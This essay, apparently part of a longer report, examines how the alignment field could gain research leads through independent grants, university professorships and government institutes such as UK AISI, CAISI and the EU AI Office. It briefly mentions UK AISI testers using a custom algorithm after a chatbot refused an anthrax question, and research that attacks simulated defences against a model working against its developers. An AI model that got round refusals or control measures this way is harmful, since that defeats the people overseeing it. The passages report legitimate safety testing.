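Several commenters on *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* were less enthusiastic. One pointed out that research intuition takes time to develop and that supervision makes everything easier, so someone working alone may take much longer to do anything good. A 50-year-old independent researcher warned that the field's main online forum might ignore a newcomer's good ideas. Another reader worried about people who long for the lifestyle and take financial risks they can't afford.

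Wentworth says experienced researchers ignore most posts they don't find promising, but are much more likely to comment if the writer asks. Even then, an independent researcher gets a few comments a month, while someone in a good team could hear objections every day. A Connector who doesn't explain a theory well enough for others to use can also face repeated rejections, which yams and colleagues say hold back both the work and the researcher.

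Independent researchers also have little computing power. BlueDot Impact's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* reports that BlueDot had made 77 of its smaller "rapid" grants, worth just over $50,000 in total, and that most had paid for computing or access to commercial models. A typical grant was a few hundred dollars, which is enough to test a commercial model or train a small one, but too little for many of the experiments that a lab's safety team would consider routine. Independent researchers are therefore freer than contributors to choose their own questions, but have the computing power to study far fewer of them.

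Short grants are a particular problem for slow work. Suppose someone needs five years to develop good judgement and has a 90% chance of getting each renewal. With six-month grants they need nine renewals, and the chance of getting all nine is 0.9⁹, or 39%. With one-year grants they need four, and the chance is 66%. If a slow agenda leaves them with less to show each time, the chance of each renewal might be 80%, and the figures fall to 13% and 41%. A refusal doesn't always end a career, because another funder may step in. Some refusals are also useful, since a researcher with no colleagues may have nobody else to tell them that an agenda isn't working.

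The timetable can make this worse. Lightcone Commons planned to answer applications received before 23 August by about 23 October, and later ones by about 23 January. Donors then have two months to pay. Someone who just misses a deadline could wait seven months for the money, which is longer than a six-month grant. The platform lets donors appoint people who can fund urgent projects immediately, so researchers whom one of these people already likes should be able to avoid the longest wait.

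After five years on grants, an independent researcher may have made more decisions about research direction than anyone their age at a lab, and would be ready for that half of a lead's job. But even a long grant gives no practice at supervision, so they may never have told a junior colleague that a project should stop.

### Where the grants led

Wentworth left his job as a data scientist in late 2018, tried several things for a year, and got his first grant in late 2019. In May 2022, Filan (2022) still introduced him in *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* as an independent researcher working on a mathematical account of abstraction. By then he had worked for at least two and a half years on an agenda he had set himself. His case shows that independent work can last, but sustaining an agenda does not require leading other people.

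Steven Byrnes took fewer risks. He took up alignment as a hobby around March 2019, while working full-time and raising children, and hoped at most to write helpful comments on other people's posts. His first original ideas turned out to be bad, and a funder that judged him only on his first year would have seen those. He blogged about better ideas for roughly a year and started looking for funding around June 2020. He couldn't join an organisation because he didn't want to move to another city. The LTFF rejected him and told him what was missing, but somebody forwarded his application and another funder made an offer a few months later. He kept his job until he had the new income.

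Timaeus began as a six-month project on developmental interpretability, which studies how a model's abilities form during training. In August 2023 it got $143,000 from four of Manifund's regrantors, including Hubinger and Ryan Kidd of MATS. The money was for a group, so it wasn't quite a personal grant. Timaeus hoped to raise $1 million to $5 million in the second quarter of 2024 if the research went well. According to Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where*, Timaeus got $455,000 from another funder in late 2023, but its first grants of more than $1 million didn't come until 2025.

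In June 2026 Timaeus merged into Resolution, a new nonprofit, together with researchers from UK AISI's alignment team. A month later Coefficient committed $160 million to it. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $52 million of this depends on hiring and computing needs. In *Regranting in 2026*, Manifund treats its first grant to Timaeus like an investment and calculates that it would now be worth $7.6 million, 53 times the original amount. The figure reflects a later funder's confidence in the merged organisation. It doesn't measure the quality of the research, and it credits Timaeus with a grant that also reflects the reputation of the UK AISI researchers.

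Joseph Bloom is the best example of a personal grant leading to a senior post, although he joined a government institute rather than a lab. He had worked independently for six months when he got $25,000 from Manifund's regrantors in July 2023, enough for another six months at $50,000 a year. He used it to release SAE Lens, a software library for interpretability research, and to work with Google DeepMind on a related project. Though he had no employer, he also collaborated on tools with Neuronpedia, another small project that Manifund had funded. He now leads model transparency at UK AISI, about three years after the grant.

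Grant recipients who gave up are harder to find, since neither Coefficient nor Manifund had much reason to include failures in what they published. Coefficient describes four past recipients of its career grants, all of whom went on to jobs or a doctorate. Manifund had an AI tool rank its regrants in hindsight and then wrote about six of the top eight.

### Following everyone who got a grant

One follow-up, Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), did include the failures. Sempere looked for the results of 23 LTFF grants at least two years after the fund made them.

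| Outcome | Grants | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | 18% |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | 13% |
| Very little information | 6 | 36% |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. If all six grants with little information had also done well, the figure would be 74%. Sempere judged the results from quick online searches and left out five other grants because of possible conflicts of interest. When he followed up with some of the grantees he had found little about, he learned that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find, so a lack of visible results doesn't always mean that a grant failed.

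The grantees included a maker of videos about AI and a community centre in Moscow, so the 48% figure doesn't measure how often independent researchers succeeded, let alone how many became leads. But Sempere noticed that people who had already done similar work did much better. That fits Byrnes, who worked unpaid for over a year before anyone funded him. It also means this route favours people who can afford to work without pay.

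A study of leads would start with everyone who received a personal research grant in a given period. The LTFF's early lists would be suitable, such as the 21 grantees in Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019). Later lists are less complete because Long-Term Future Fund's *July 2021* (2021) records that public reports had become optional for grantees. One, three and five years after their first grant, each person would report who chooses their research questions, how many people they supervise and, if they had stopped, why. People with a lasting agenda but no team would count separately from those who lead a group. If 20 of 200 researchers had become leads, the true rate would probably lie between 6% and 15%.

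We can't work out that rate from success stories. Manifund argues that a few of them can prove the value of its programme, because most of the benefit comes from rare successes. This is a fair argument for a donor who wants to know whether the whole budget was worth spending, but it doesn't help a software engineer decide whether to resign. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, its regrantors have backed 201 projects. Manifund could tell the same six stories whether ten of the other projects had produced leads or a hundred had.

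The study would also need applicants who didn't get a grant, but the public lists don't include them. Lightcone Commons has many of their names because it has imported recent applications from the LTFF and Manifund. It could ask all its applicants now for permission to contact them in 2029 and 2031, before anybody knows which of them will become leads.

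## Can universities supply research leads?

A doctorate lasts much longer than most personal grants, and the student works under someone whose job includes training researchers. 80,000 Hours thinks the main benefit of a PhD is probably practice at setting and carrying out your own research agenda. But students often work for long periods with very little feedback, and how much they learn depends on their supervisor, whose quality is hard to judge in advance.

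### How one professor produces several leads

A principal investigator, the university researcher who heads a group and raises its money, might supervise five doctoral students at a time. If each degree takes five years and one student starts every year, one also graduates every year. Some graduates go on to head groups and can then train students too.

Suppose universities appoint ten alignment professors in autumn 2026, and each takes one new student a year. The first ten students graduate in 2031, and 60 will have graduated by the end of 2036. Suppose also that 30% of graduates become alignment leads after three more years of research. None will be leads in 2031. By the end of 2036, the 30 who graduated from 2031 to 2033 will have completed those three years, and about nine of them will be leads. The table shows how much this result depends on the assumptions.

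| Share of graduates who become leads | By 2031, if they lead straight away | By 2036, if they lead straight away | By 2031, after three more years | By 2036, after three more years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1 or 2 | 9 | 0 | 4 or 5 |
| 30% | 3 | 18 | 0 | 9 |
| 50% | 5 | 30 | 0 | 15 |

Including the professors, who are also leads, the total with a 30% share and a three-year wait is 10 leads by 2031 and 19 by 2036. That would be a large addition to a field with perhaps 60 to 120 leads. The professors would also supervise 50 students between them by 2030, which would help with the shortage of supervision much sooner.

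All this assumes that the ten professors weren't already leading alignment research. *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026) compares 11,535 American academics who changed university between 2011 and 2020 with more than 200,000 who stayed. Movers found new co-authors but didn't become uniformly more productive, and prestigious universities drew academics away from less prestigious ones. If a prestigious university fills a new alignment chair with a professor who already leads alignment research elsewhere, the field has the same number of leads as before, unless the other university replaces that professor.

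The professors also have to stay. If each has a 10% chance of leaving every year, and the field loses the students who would have graduated after their professor left, the number of new leads in 2036 falls from nine to about five.

Over a longer period, the number of professors grows only if each one trains more than one successor. A professor who stays for 30 years will produce about 26 PhD graduates. Only 20% of new AI PhDs went into academia in 2022, down from 41.6% in 2011, according to the American AI Index, as cited in 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026). If a quarter of those who enter academia eventually lead their own group, the professor will have 1.3 successors, compared with 0.3 for a professor who leaves after ten years.

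The 20% may be too low for this purpose. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) found that 47% of people who finished computer science doctorates in 2020 were in academia three years later, compared with 61% of the 2005 group. The sample covers all of computer science but includes only people who had published at its conferences. At 47%, the professor who stays for 30 years has about three successors, and the one who leaves after ten still has fewer than one.

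### Why short AI timelines weaken the case

Training leads this way is slow, so they may arrive too late. 80,000 Hours considers it plausible that AI will transform society by the end of the 2030s. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that new human leads stop being useful, because AI systems do their job or because the important decisions are over. Someone who starts leading in 2034 then has a 43% chance of starting in time, compared with 81% for someone who starts in 2028. At 20% a year, the chances fall to 17% and 64%. On these assumptions, a lead in 2034 is worth between a quarter and a half as much to a funder as a lead in 2028.

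80,000 Hours nevertheless tells prospective students not to worry much about timelines. It argues that students do useful research during the degree, that they can drop out if AI advances faster than expected, and that how well a PhD suits someone matters more than the delay. This is good advice for students but less useful to funders, because people in shorter programmes such as the MATS Residency also do useful research while they learn. If timelines are short, the case for new professors rests mostly on what they and their students discover in the next few years, and less on the leads who graduate in the 2030s.

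### Counting alignment professors

80,000 Hours' *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety* lists 58 people. Of these, 38 work at institutions in the United States, six in Canada, six in Britain, two each in Israel and Switzerland, and one each in Belgium, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic and Australia. Berkeley has five and Oxford four. Nobody on the list works in China, although the 2025 headcount of the field includes a group of ten at Peking University.

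That headcount includes 15 active professor-led university groups with about 126 people in total, roughly a fifth of the technical staff counted. Eleven of the 15 are led by someone on the 80,000 Hours list. If the two lists were independent, 80,000 Hours would have found about 73% of the relevant professors, and the total would be 58 divided by 0.73, or about 79. But well-known people are likely to appear on both lists, so the true number is probably higher.

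Some of the 58 have also taken other jobs. Sam Bowman is still listed as a professor at New York University, though he works at Anthropic and the headcount records his university group as closed in 2024. Anca Dragan, one of the five at Berkeley, has joined Google DeepMind. Yoshua Bengio now runs LawZero.

Neither list records appointments, so they can't show directly how many professors universities added in 2025 and 2026. The headcount does give founding dates, and only one of the 15 university groups started after 2022, compared with 29 of the other organisations. New professors take a while to become visible, which explains some of the difference, but most of the field's recent growth still seems to have happened outside universities.

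Any total also depends on what counts as alignment. The Stanford Center for AI Safety is the largest university entry in the headcount, with 20 people. Two of the three faculty directors listed in Stanford's *Our People* are in the aeronautics department, and the center's work includes checking that autonomous systems are safe. This work is valuable, and some of its methods may carry over to language models, but a researcher who studies whether an aircraft will avoid a collision doesn't necessarily study whether a model is deceiving its developers. Without Stanford, the university total falls from 126 to 106.

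Broader definitions quickly become useless for this purpose. The University of Edinburgh's page of supervisors interested in "trustworthiness, ethics, safety, security and privacy" includes a professor of quantum programming and another who works on cryptography and blockchains. A very narrow definition excludes too many people. The 80,000 Hours list has 11 people under interpretability and 13 under truthful and honest AI, and many of them might describe their work as ordinary machine learning or language research. Their students may still learn what an alignment lead needs to know, except perhaps why a system could become dangerous.

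A sensible test is whether a professor could supervise a thesis on preventing an AI system from pursuing the wrong aims. Probably between 50 and 150 professors would pass, but nobody has applied the test, and the upper figure is a guess.

### Why universities have so few

Universities may have created too few jobs. According to Inside Higher Ed, a report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American think tank, found that AI experts were still interested in academic careers but that universities hadn't hired enough of them to keep up with the number of students. If so, the well-known departures to companies weren't the main cause of the shortage. The report predates the departures of 2026, so departures may now matter more.

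An alignment researcher who applies for one of these jobs has to persuade people from other fields. In the United States, a new professor usually has about six years to earn tenure, a permanent post, and the committee relies heavily on peer-reviewed papers and letters from senior academics elsewhere. Suppose a researcher spends two of those years working out how AI systems could learn to hide their aims, and publishes the work as a series of blog posts. Even if every safety team has read the posts, the committee will see a two-year gap in the researcher's publication record, and it may have no member who can judge the quality of the posts.

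Researchers who publish at leading conferences become more attractive to companies. Miserocchi and colleagues studied about 18,000 people who first submitted to ICLR, a leading AI conference, between 2017 and 2020. They compared people whose papers were accepted with people whose papers had similar ratings but weren't accepted. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six large technology companies by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years, with the largest effect among students and postdocs. For female students, however, acceptance raised the chance of getting a tenure-track job and did not change the chance of joining these companies.

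They also found that papers at AI conferences predict an academic job less well than papers in other areas of computer science. This may be because hiring committees value AI papers less, but it seems at least as likely that the people who write them prefer to work in industry.

Industry pays top AI researchers far more than universities do. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) followed 42,000 AI researchers in American employment records. In 2021 the top 1% in industry earned $1.94 million a year and the top 1% in universities earned $392,000, both in 2015 dollars. The gap had grown fivefold in twenty years. Most alignment professors aren't in the top 1%, so a better guide for them is the 63% rise in earnings among researchers who left academia, relative to similar researchers who changed jobs within it. Many people would turn down that increase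 for work they believed in, if they could do it at a university.

Universities can't supply research leads for some kinds of alignment research. According to 爱范儿, academic groups built about 65% of large machine learning models on their own in the early 2010s, but have built fewer than 10% in the 2020s. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in 2021 the American government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent the same amount on DeepMind alone.

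A professor who proves theorems doesn't need access to a frontier model, and much interpretability research can use models that anyone can download. So a lack of computing power limits which questions a university group can study but still leaves many open to it. Students will get less practice with the largest models, which matters if they later want to lead a team at a lab.

### Professors who moved to labs

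The Atlantic counted more than 80 current and former professors at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind in 2026. TuttoTech's *Le Big Tech svuotano le università* (2026), which summarises the article, reports that Anthropic hired an economist from Stanford, a physicist from Maryland, a philosopher from Texas and the head of Berkeley's electrical engineering and computer science department. The count probably understates academic departures in general and greatly overstates departures to alignment, since companies hire most professors for other work.

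The moves by Bowman and Dragan clearly affect safety research. Dragan went to DeepMind because she wanted the data, computing power and budget that frontier safety work requires. The effect of Sanmi Koyejo's move is less certain. He joined Meta in July 2026 from Stanford, where he directed a group on trustworthy AI, and it wasn't clear whether he would keep teaching.

Some professors take leave instead of resigning, which lets them return. 张 reports in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* that Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most colleagues on leave at AI labs to stay in industry, because it would be very hard to give up a lab's resources and return to a few graduate students and little equipment. BCG's *how universities lead ai research* described Jared Kaplan, who co-founded Anthropic, as still on leave from a physics professorship at Johns Hopkins.

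The longer-term record is a bit more encouraging. About 70% of the researchers who moved from universities to companies were still in companies five years later, so up to 30% may have returned. A professor who comes back after three years at a lab would know things about frontier models that the university's other supervisors don't.

Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers under 40 were about six times as likely to leave universities as older ones, which is worrying because most new professors are young. But they count anyone on a university payroll who has published a paper. That includes postdocs, who have to find another job when their temporary contracts end, so the rate for young professors must be lower than the rate for all researchers under 40.

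Those who leave also publish much less. Akcigit and colleagues found 65% fewer papers a year after a permanent move, and Miserocchi and colleagues found a 57% drop after five years, or 46% for AI papers alone. The loss may be smaller in alignment, because the papers that companies still release tend to be about safety rather than the capabilities of their most advanced models.

### What students lose when a professor leaves

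The best evidence comes from startups. Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, counted 211 AI professors who fully or partly left North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 149 took jobs in industry and 62 founded companies. They then looked at how many students from the same universities later founded AI startups.

When a university lost more tenured AI professors than usual (by one standard deviation), the number of its students who became AI founders fell by nearly 5%, and their startups raised about 20% less early funding. The effect appeared only when the professors had left four to six years before the students graduated. Departures one to three years before graduation made no significant difference, presumably because those students had already learned something from the professors.

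Gofman and Jin checked several other explanations. Universities that lost professors did not attract fewer prizewinning PhD students. Their students also founded just as many other technology companies, so a general decline at the university can't explain the result. Lost teaching fits the evidence best. The effect was strongest for students with master's degrees and doctorates, and for departures of deep learning specialists.

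A 5% fall is small, and founding a company is very different from leading research, but the effect on alignment could be larger. A big computer science department that loses one AI professor has others, while 24 of the 36 institutions on the 80,000 Hours list have only one name, so at many of them a single resignation could leave students with nobody to supervise an alignment thesis. If the same delay applies, the departures of 2026 will mainly affect people who graduate between 2030 and 2032.

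### Paying for professors or paying for students

Companies have sometimes given money to the universities they hired from. 이 describes several cases in *연구실서 빅테크로… 기업에 쏠리는 AI 인재·연산자원*. Google gave $600,000 to Geoffrey Hinton's group at Toronto shortly before announcing it was buying his company. When DeepMind hired seven researchers from Oxford in 2014, it gave the university millions of dollars for research, and three professors among the seven kept their university posts. After Apple bought Carlos Guestrin's startup, the University of Washington got a $1 million endowment for an AI chair named for him.

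Universities usually spend 4% to 5% of an endowment each year, so $1 million yields $40,000 to $50,000, which is enough to top up an existing professor's salary but not to fund a new post. If a new post costs $250,000 a year, a donor needs about $5.6 million to endow it. Ten posts would cost $56 million, or just under 6% of what Coefficient Giving plans to spend on AI safety in 2026. The donor would still depend on a university to create the posts and on its committees to choose people who do alignment research.

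Paying for students is easier. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, runs a network of academics called the *AI Existential Safety Community*. Professors who join can apply for money to support doctoral students and postdocs who work on existential safety. The institute also awards its own PhD and postdoctoral fellowships and directs applicants to the network for supervisors.

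Funding one more student for each person on the 80,000 Hours list would add 58 students, more than ten new professors could supervise. At an assumed $100,000 per student, this would cost $5.8 million a year. The students could start next autumn, while appointing a professor often takes a year and filling the group takes several more. But a professor who already has eight students may have little time for a ninth, and funding students doesn't increase the number of supervisors. A funder should probably pay for students if it expects AI to change everything by 2032, and for professorships as well if it thinks the field has 20 years.

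Project grants like those from UK AISI's Alignment Project may lead a professor to move part of their research group into alignment, but they don't require the university to hire anyone.

### Do academic incentives suit alignment?

Professors can criticise an AI company without asking its permission to publish. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier, 2026) explains why several academics turned down the labs, and warns that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build. A tenured professor can also spend ten years on a theory that might fail, which very few lab employees or grant recipients could do.

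Some evidence suggests that universities also support a wider range of ideas. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites studies which found that AI research, especially when industry is involved, is increasingly concentrated on a limited number of tasks and methods. Another study, cited by Miserocchi and colleagues, found that academics were more likely to produce novel work, although industry researchers got more citations. If the field needs more people who can originate research agendas, some of them should be trained in universities.

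A reviewer's idea of novelty can be quite different from what alignment needs. Suppose a widely used test for deception might be measuring something else, and it could take a student a year to check. If the test turns out to be fine, the result would reassure everyone who relies on it, but a conference may reject the paper because it contains nothing new. A variation on the test with a new name would be easier to publish. The student needs several papers to get a job, so the supervisor may reasonably recommend the variation, and the student learns to choose questions by how easily the results can be published.

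According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, companies favour research on alignment and pre-release testing over research on problems that appear once people use a system. This slightly weakens the argument that alignment needs professors because companies neglect it. Independence is a better argument for involving professors, since a company can do a lot of alignment research and still be a poor judge of its own models.

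On balance, academia suits alignment researchers well if they have tenure, but much less well if they are still trying to get it. This is a problem for any plan based on new appointments. A professor who starts in 2026 will probably face a tenure decision around 2032, so their first students will do their whole degrees while their supervisor is under the most pressure to publish. A donor who pays for a post could ask the department to agree in advance that careful replications and widely used safety tests will count towards tenure. Some departments would refuse, but the donor could then offer the money to another.

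## Can government institutes recruit senior technical leaders?

A government can hire a senior alignment researcher without a tenure committee's approval, but it has to fit the person into civil-service pay scales and security rules, and the next minister may want somebody else. Three bodies have tried to recruit senior researchers since 2023: UK AISI, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. By October 2026 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but nearly everything described here happened under the old name.

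### What a government tester has to decide

In spring 2026, four experts at UK AISI tried to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). When it refused, they turned to a custom algorithm. A skilled contributor can do this work, but if the attack fails, a research lead has to decide whether the company's defence is good or the testers gave up too early. If the attack succeeds, the company's scientists may reply that no real criminal could have done the same, and the institute needs somebody who can argue with them as an equal.

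Some risks have no standard test. Geoffrey Irving had led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he joined UK AISI in April 2024. In *Why I joined AISI*, he recalls asking what he would work on there if other people had evaluations covered. When somebody asked what he thought, he wrote a long list on the whiteboard. At first he spent most of his time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to use.

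UK AISI also started research on controlling a model that might work against its developers. Irving writes in *Reflections on AISI* that no company had defences against this in place at the time, so the researchers had to simulate the defences and then attack them. Nobody had written a test plan that a good contributor could follow.

### What governments offer instead of lab pay

Ordinary federal salaries in the United States top out a little below $200,000, which is less than the bottom of METR's salary range for a research stream lead. UK AISI adds a technical allowance to the normal civil-service salary, but no government can offer shares.

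CAISI also has very little money. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. If CAISI could pay the $555,000 that OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, that one person would cost more than 5% of the budget. METR has secured commitments worth seven times CAISI's yearly budget.

Governments can offer access that no company can. According to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, CAISI works with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, and its scientists examine models before release. A lead there could compare unreleased models from several rivals, while a lead at Anthropic sees only Anthropic's. Governments also have secret information. When AISI advertised for a new team to study how AI agents could cause harm, it promised that the team would draw on the national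 security community.

Influence is the other attraction. AISI's 2026 job notice *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* mentions direct lines to the Prime Minister's office. In Irving's first few days, colleagues asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, safety promises that AI companies made in 2024.

Irving also moved because he thought safety was progressing slowly compared with AI itself, and that technical work connected with policy was particularly short of senior researchers. He had felt uneasy at the labs because safety work there can speed up AI as well as make it safer. He asked many people for advice, and all but one preferred UK AISI.

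He assumed at the time that he was giving up most technical safety research, because he believed it belonged inside the companies. He later called this "a bad take" and blamed his "AI lab blinders". He still thinks some research goes most smoothly at a company, but he came to believe that safety teams there try a fairly narrow range of approaches, which leaves plenty for outsiders to do.

Irving's case shows that a government can attract a senior researcher for less than a lab would pay, but not how many others would do the same. He had already spent eight years in industry, according to TIME, and a lower salary is easier to accept after years of high ones.

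### Who leads the technical work

| | UK AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior technical people | Geoffrey Irving until 2026, Chris Summerfield, Jade Leung | Paul Christiano, head of AI safety in 2024 and later an adviser | Alessandro Abate, scientific adviser, and Matthieu Delescluse, head of the safety unit |
| Where they came from | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, University of Oxford | OpenAI, Alignment Research Center | University of Oxford, digital policy |
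| Overall head | Adam Beaumont, interim | Arvind Raman, acting | Lucilla Sioli, appointed in 2024 |
| Time to fill a senior post | Irving started about four months after joining | No permanent director since July 2026 | About 18 months for the safety head, and up to 27 for the adviser |

Early on, UK AISI put people with research reputations in charge of its technical work. AISI says Irving and Summerfield between them had led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and that Leung, the chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team. The overall director has had a different background. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Beaumont, from the British intelligence agency GCHQ, had replaced Oliver Ilott.

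The EU took much longer to find technical leaders. Euronews (2024) reported that Sioli, who headed the AI Office when it opened in 2024, had been an EU official since 1997. By mid-June the Commission had filled every senior post except chief scientific adviser and head of the AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024). Those two posts most needed someone who could judge research.

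The European Commission first looked among its own staff for a lead scientific adviser to its AI Office, according to MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. Petropoulos and Reddel, in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, objected that an official with the right credentials would be hard to find. They also warned that, because the adviser would influence hiring, the office would struggle to attract other scientists without a well-qualified person in the post. As they had expected of the internal search, the Commission found nobody suitable inside the EU institutions, and it opened the search to outsiders, according to MLex's *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser*.

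Kroet (2025) reported in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* that dozens of people had applied to be the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, but the post was still empty in May 2025, about six months after the vacancy opened. When the EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect that August, the office had neither a scientific adviser nor a head of safety. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that Delescluse became head of the safety unit in December. He had two decades of experience in digital policy, which is useful in a regulator but isn't experience of leading research.

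By mid-August 2026, the AI Office had finally appointed Alessandro Abate as its Lead Scientific Advisor. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* describes him as a professor who studies how to verify and control systems that behave partly at random. He may need time to learn how language models could become dangerous, but he has the research experience that the Commission couldn't find among its officials.

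### Citizenship and security clearance

The Commission told Kroet that it would prefer an adviser from a European country. EU rules allow it to hire people from elsewhere under certain conditions, but it had reason to be cautious. In 2023 it chose an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as chief economist, a role in which she would have had a say in fines on large American technology companies. She withdrew after a political backlash that included criticism from French President Macron.

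A preference like this rules out much of the field. Only three of the 58 alignment professors on the 80,000 Hours list work in the EU, although some of the others are presumably EU citizens. The Commission did look outside the EU, since Abate came from a British university.

US federal jobs normally require citizenship. The British civil service accepts some foreigners but reserves certain sensitive posts for British nationals. Staff who test whether a model could help someone build a weapon may also need security clearance, which takes time and is harder to get for people who have recently lived abroad.

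A government that applies several reasonable rules can easily end up with almost nobody to hire, because each restriction shrinks the pool left by the others. Suppose the world has 90 alignment leads, the middle of the earlier estimate. If half could meet one government's citizenship and clearance rules, and one in five of those would accept its pay, that government has nine possible recruits. If it also excludes anyone with recent ties to a company it tests, and half of the nine have such ties, four or five remain. The shares in this example are guesses.

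### Why Britain found it easier

Britain's best decision was probably to hire well-known researchers early. They attract other people, as senior hires do at the labs, and Irving promises juniors good mentors in an advertisement for UK AISI. The institute now has more than 100 technical staff, twice the number listed in the 2025 headcount of the field. The EU left senior hiring until later. By May 2025 its AI Office had 100 posts and was planning 140, but it still had no scientific adviser to help choose technical staff.

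UK AISI also had unusual freedom for a government body. Its founders designed it like a startup. Irving says that when the institute got good results by working differently, officials gave it more freedom, and that some of the early friction has gone. The same approach could help other governments, but only if they give a new body that freedom before it has any results.

Britain's success may have other explanations. Google DeepMind is based in London, so a researcher there could join UK AISI without moving. The AI Office is a regulator and needs many lawyers and policy specialists, so the two staff totals aren't fully comparable. Three institutes are too few to tell how much each difference mattered.

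The Commission has since found a way to use senior experts without hiring them as staff. In June 2026 it appointed 60 independent experts to a scientific panel for two years, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). A professor who would never move to Brussels may be willing to serve on a panel. But panel members can't easily supervise the office's staff every week or judge at short notice whether a test has gone wrong.

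### Political change in Washington

The American institute, which opened as the US AI Safety Institute, also started with a well-known research lead. Paul Christiano was its head of AI safety in April 2024. The Trump administration reformed the institute in 2025 to serve as industry's main point of contact with the government, according to NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses it. By March 2026 its areas of focus included getting more of the economy to use AI, promoting American AI abroad and tracking competition with China (NIST, 2026). It still tested models, but a researcher worried about losing control of AI would have found these areas less appealing than the focus on safety suggested by its old name.

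In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* reported that the administration pushed him out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. A department official gave a different account in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), thanking Burns and saying the department had decided to go in another direction while he was still completing the steps to join.

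His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. Fall resigned after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, though in April the department had announced him simply as the next director. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over as acting director while still running the rest of NIST. He is a distinguished engineer whose research includes atomic force microscopy and human biomechanics, according to ANSI (2026). In July the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but it still hadn't done so by November.

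CAISI also stopped publishing its test results. In June, Senator Budd asked the White House about reports that someone had ordered CAISI to stop (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). Researchers build their reputations by publishing, so a lead who spends three years on secret tests will have trouble showing the next employer what they did.

The White House has meanwhile taken more control. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported a plan in October to move three senior CAISI officials there. Critics told the Associated Press that this could politicise the centre's findings, while others thought it might bring more influence and money, and both are plausible. Closeness to power need not deter researchers, since UK AISI uses its closeness to the Prime Minister to attract staff. The rapid changes of director and the end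 of publication are more likely to deter them.

Britain's politics also changed when it elected a new government in July 2024, and ministers later replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name. Irving stayed through both changes and rose from research director to chief scientist. A change of government therefore doesn't have to drive senior researchers away, provided the new ministers leave the technical leaders in place.

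### Paul Christiano's move to the OpenAI Foundation

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit for theoretical research, where he also launched a project to test advanced models. That project later became METR.

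Paul Christiano's job at the US AI Safety Institute was to design and run tests of the most advanced models, particularly for abilities that could threaten national security, according to NIST's *Paul Christiano* (2024). His role also included advising on how to reduce the risks. He stayed when the Trump administration turned the institute into CAISI, and later became a senior technical adviser.

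In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. He also joined its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across OpenAI. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to the Foundation's announcement, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining it. He kept his government post and agreed to recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

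In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He didn't think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to make that risk acceptable. But he thought a company could do a lot on its own, such as by slowing down when necessary or sharing evidence about the dangers, and he wanted to help OpenAI do so. He said joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

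The second recusal was necessary because Christiano helps to oversee OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic. If CAISI found a serious flaw in Anthropic's model, OpenAI could benefit from its rival's delay, and Christiano would know confidential details about a competitor.

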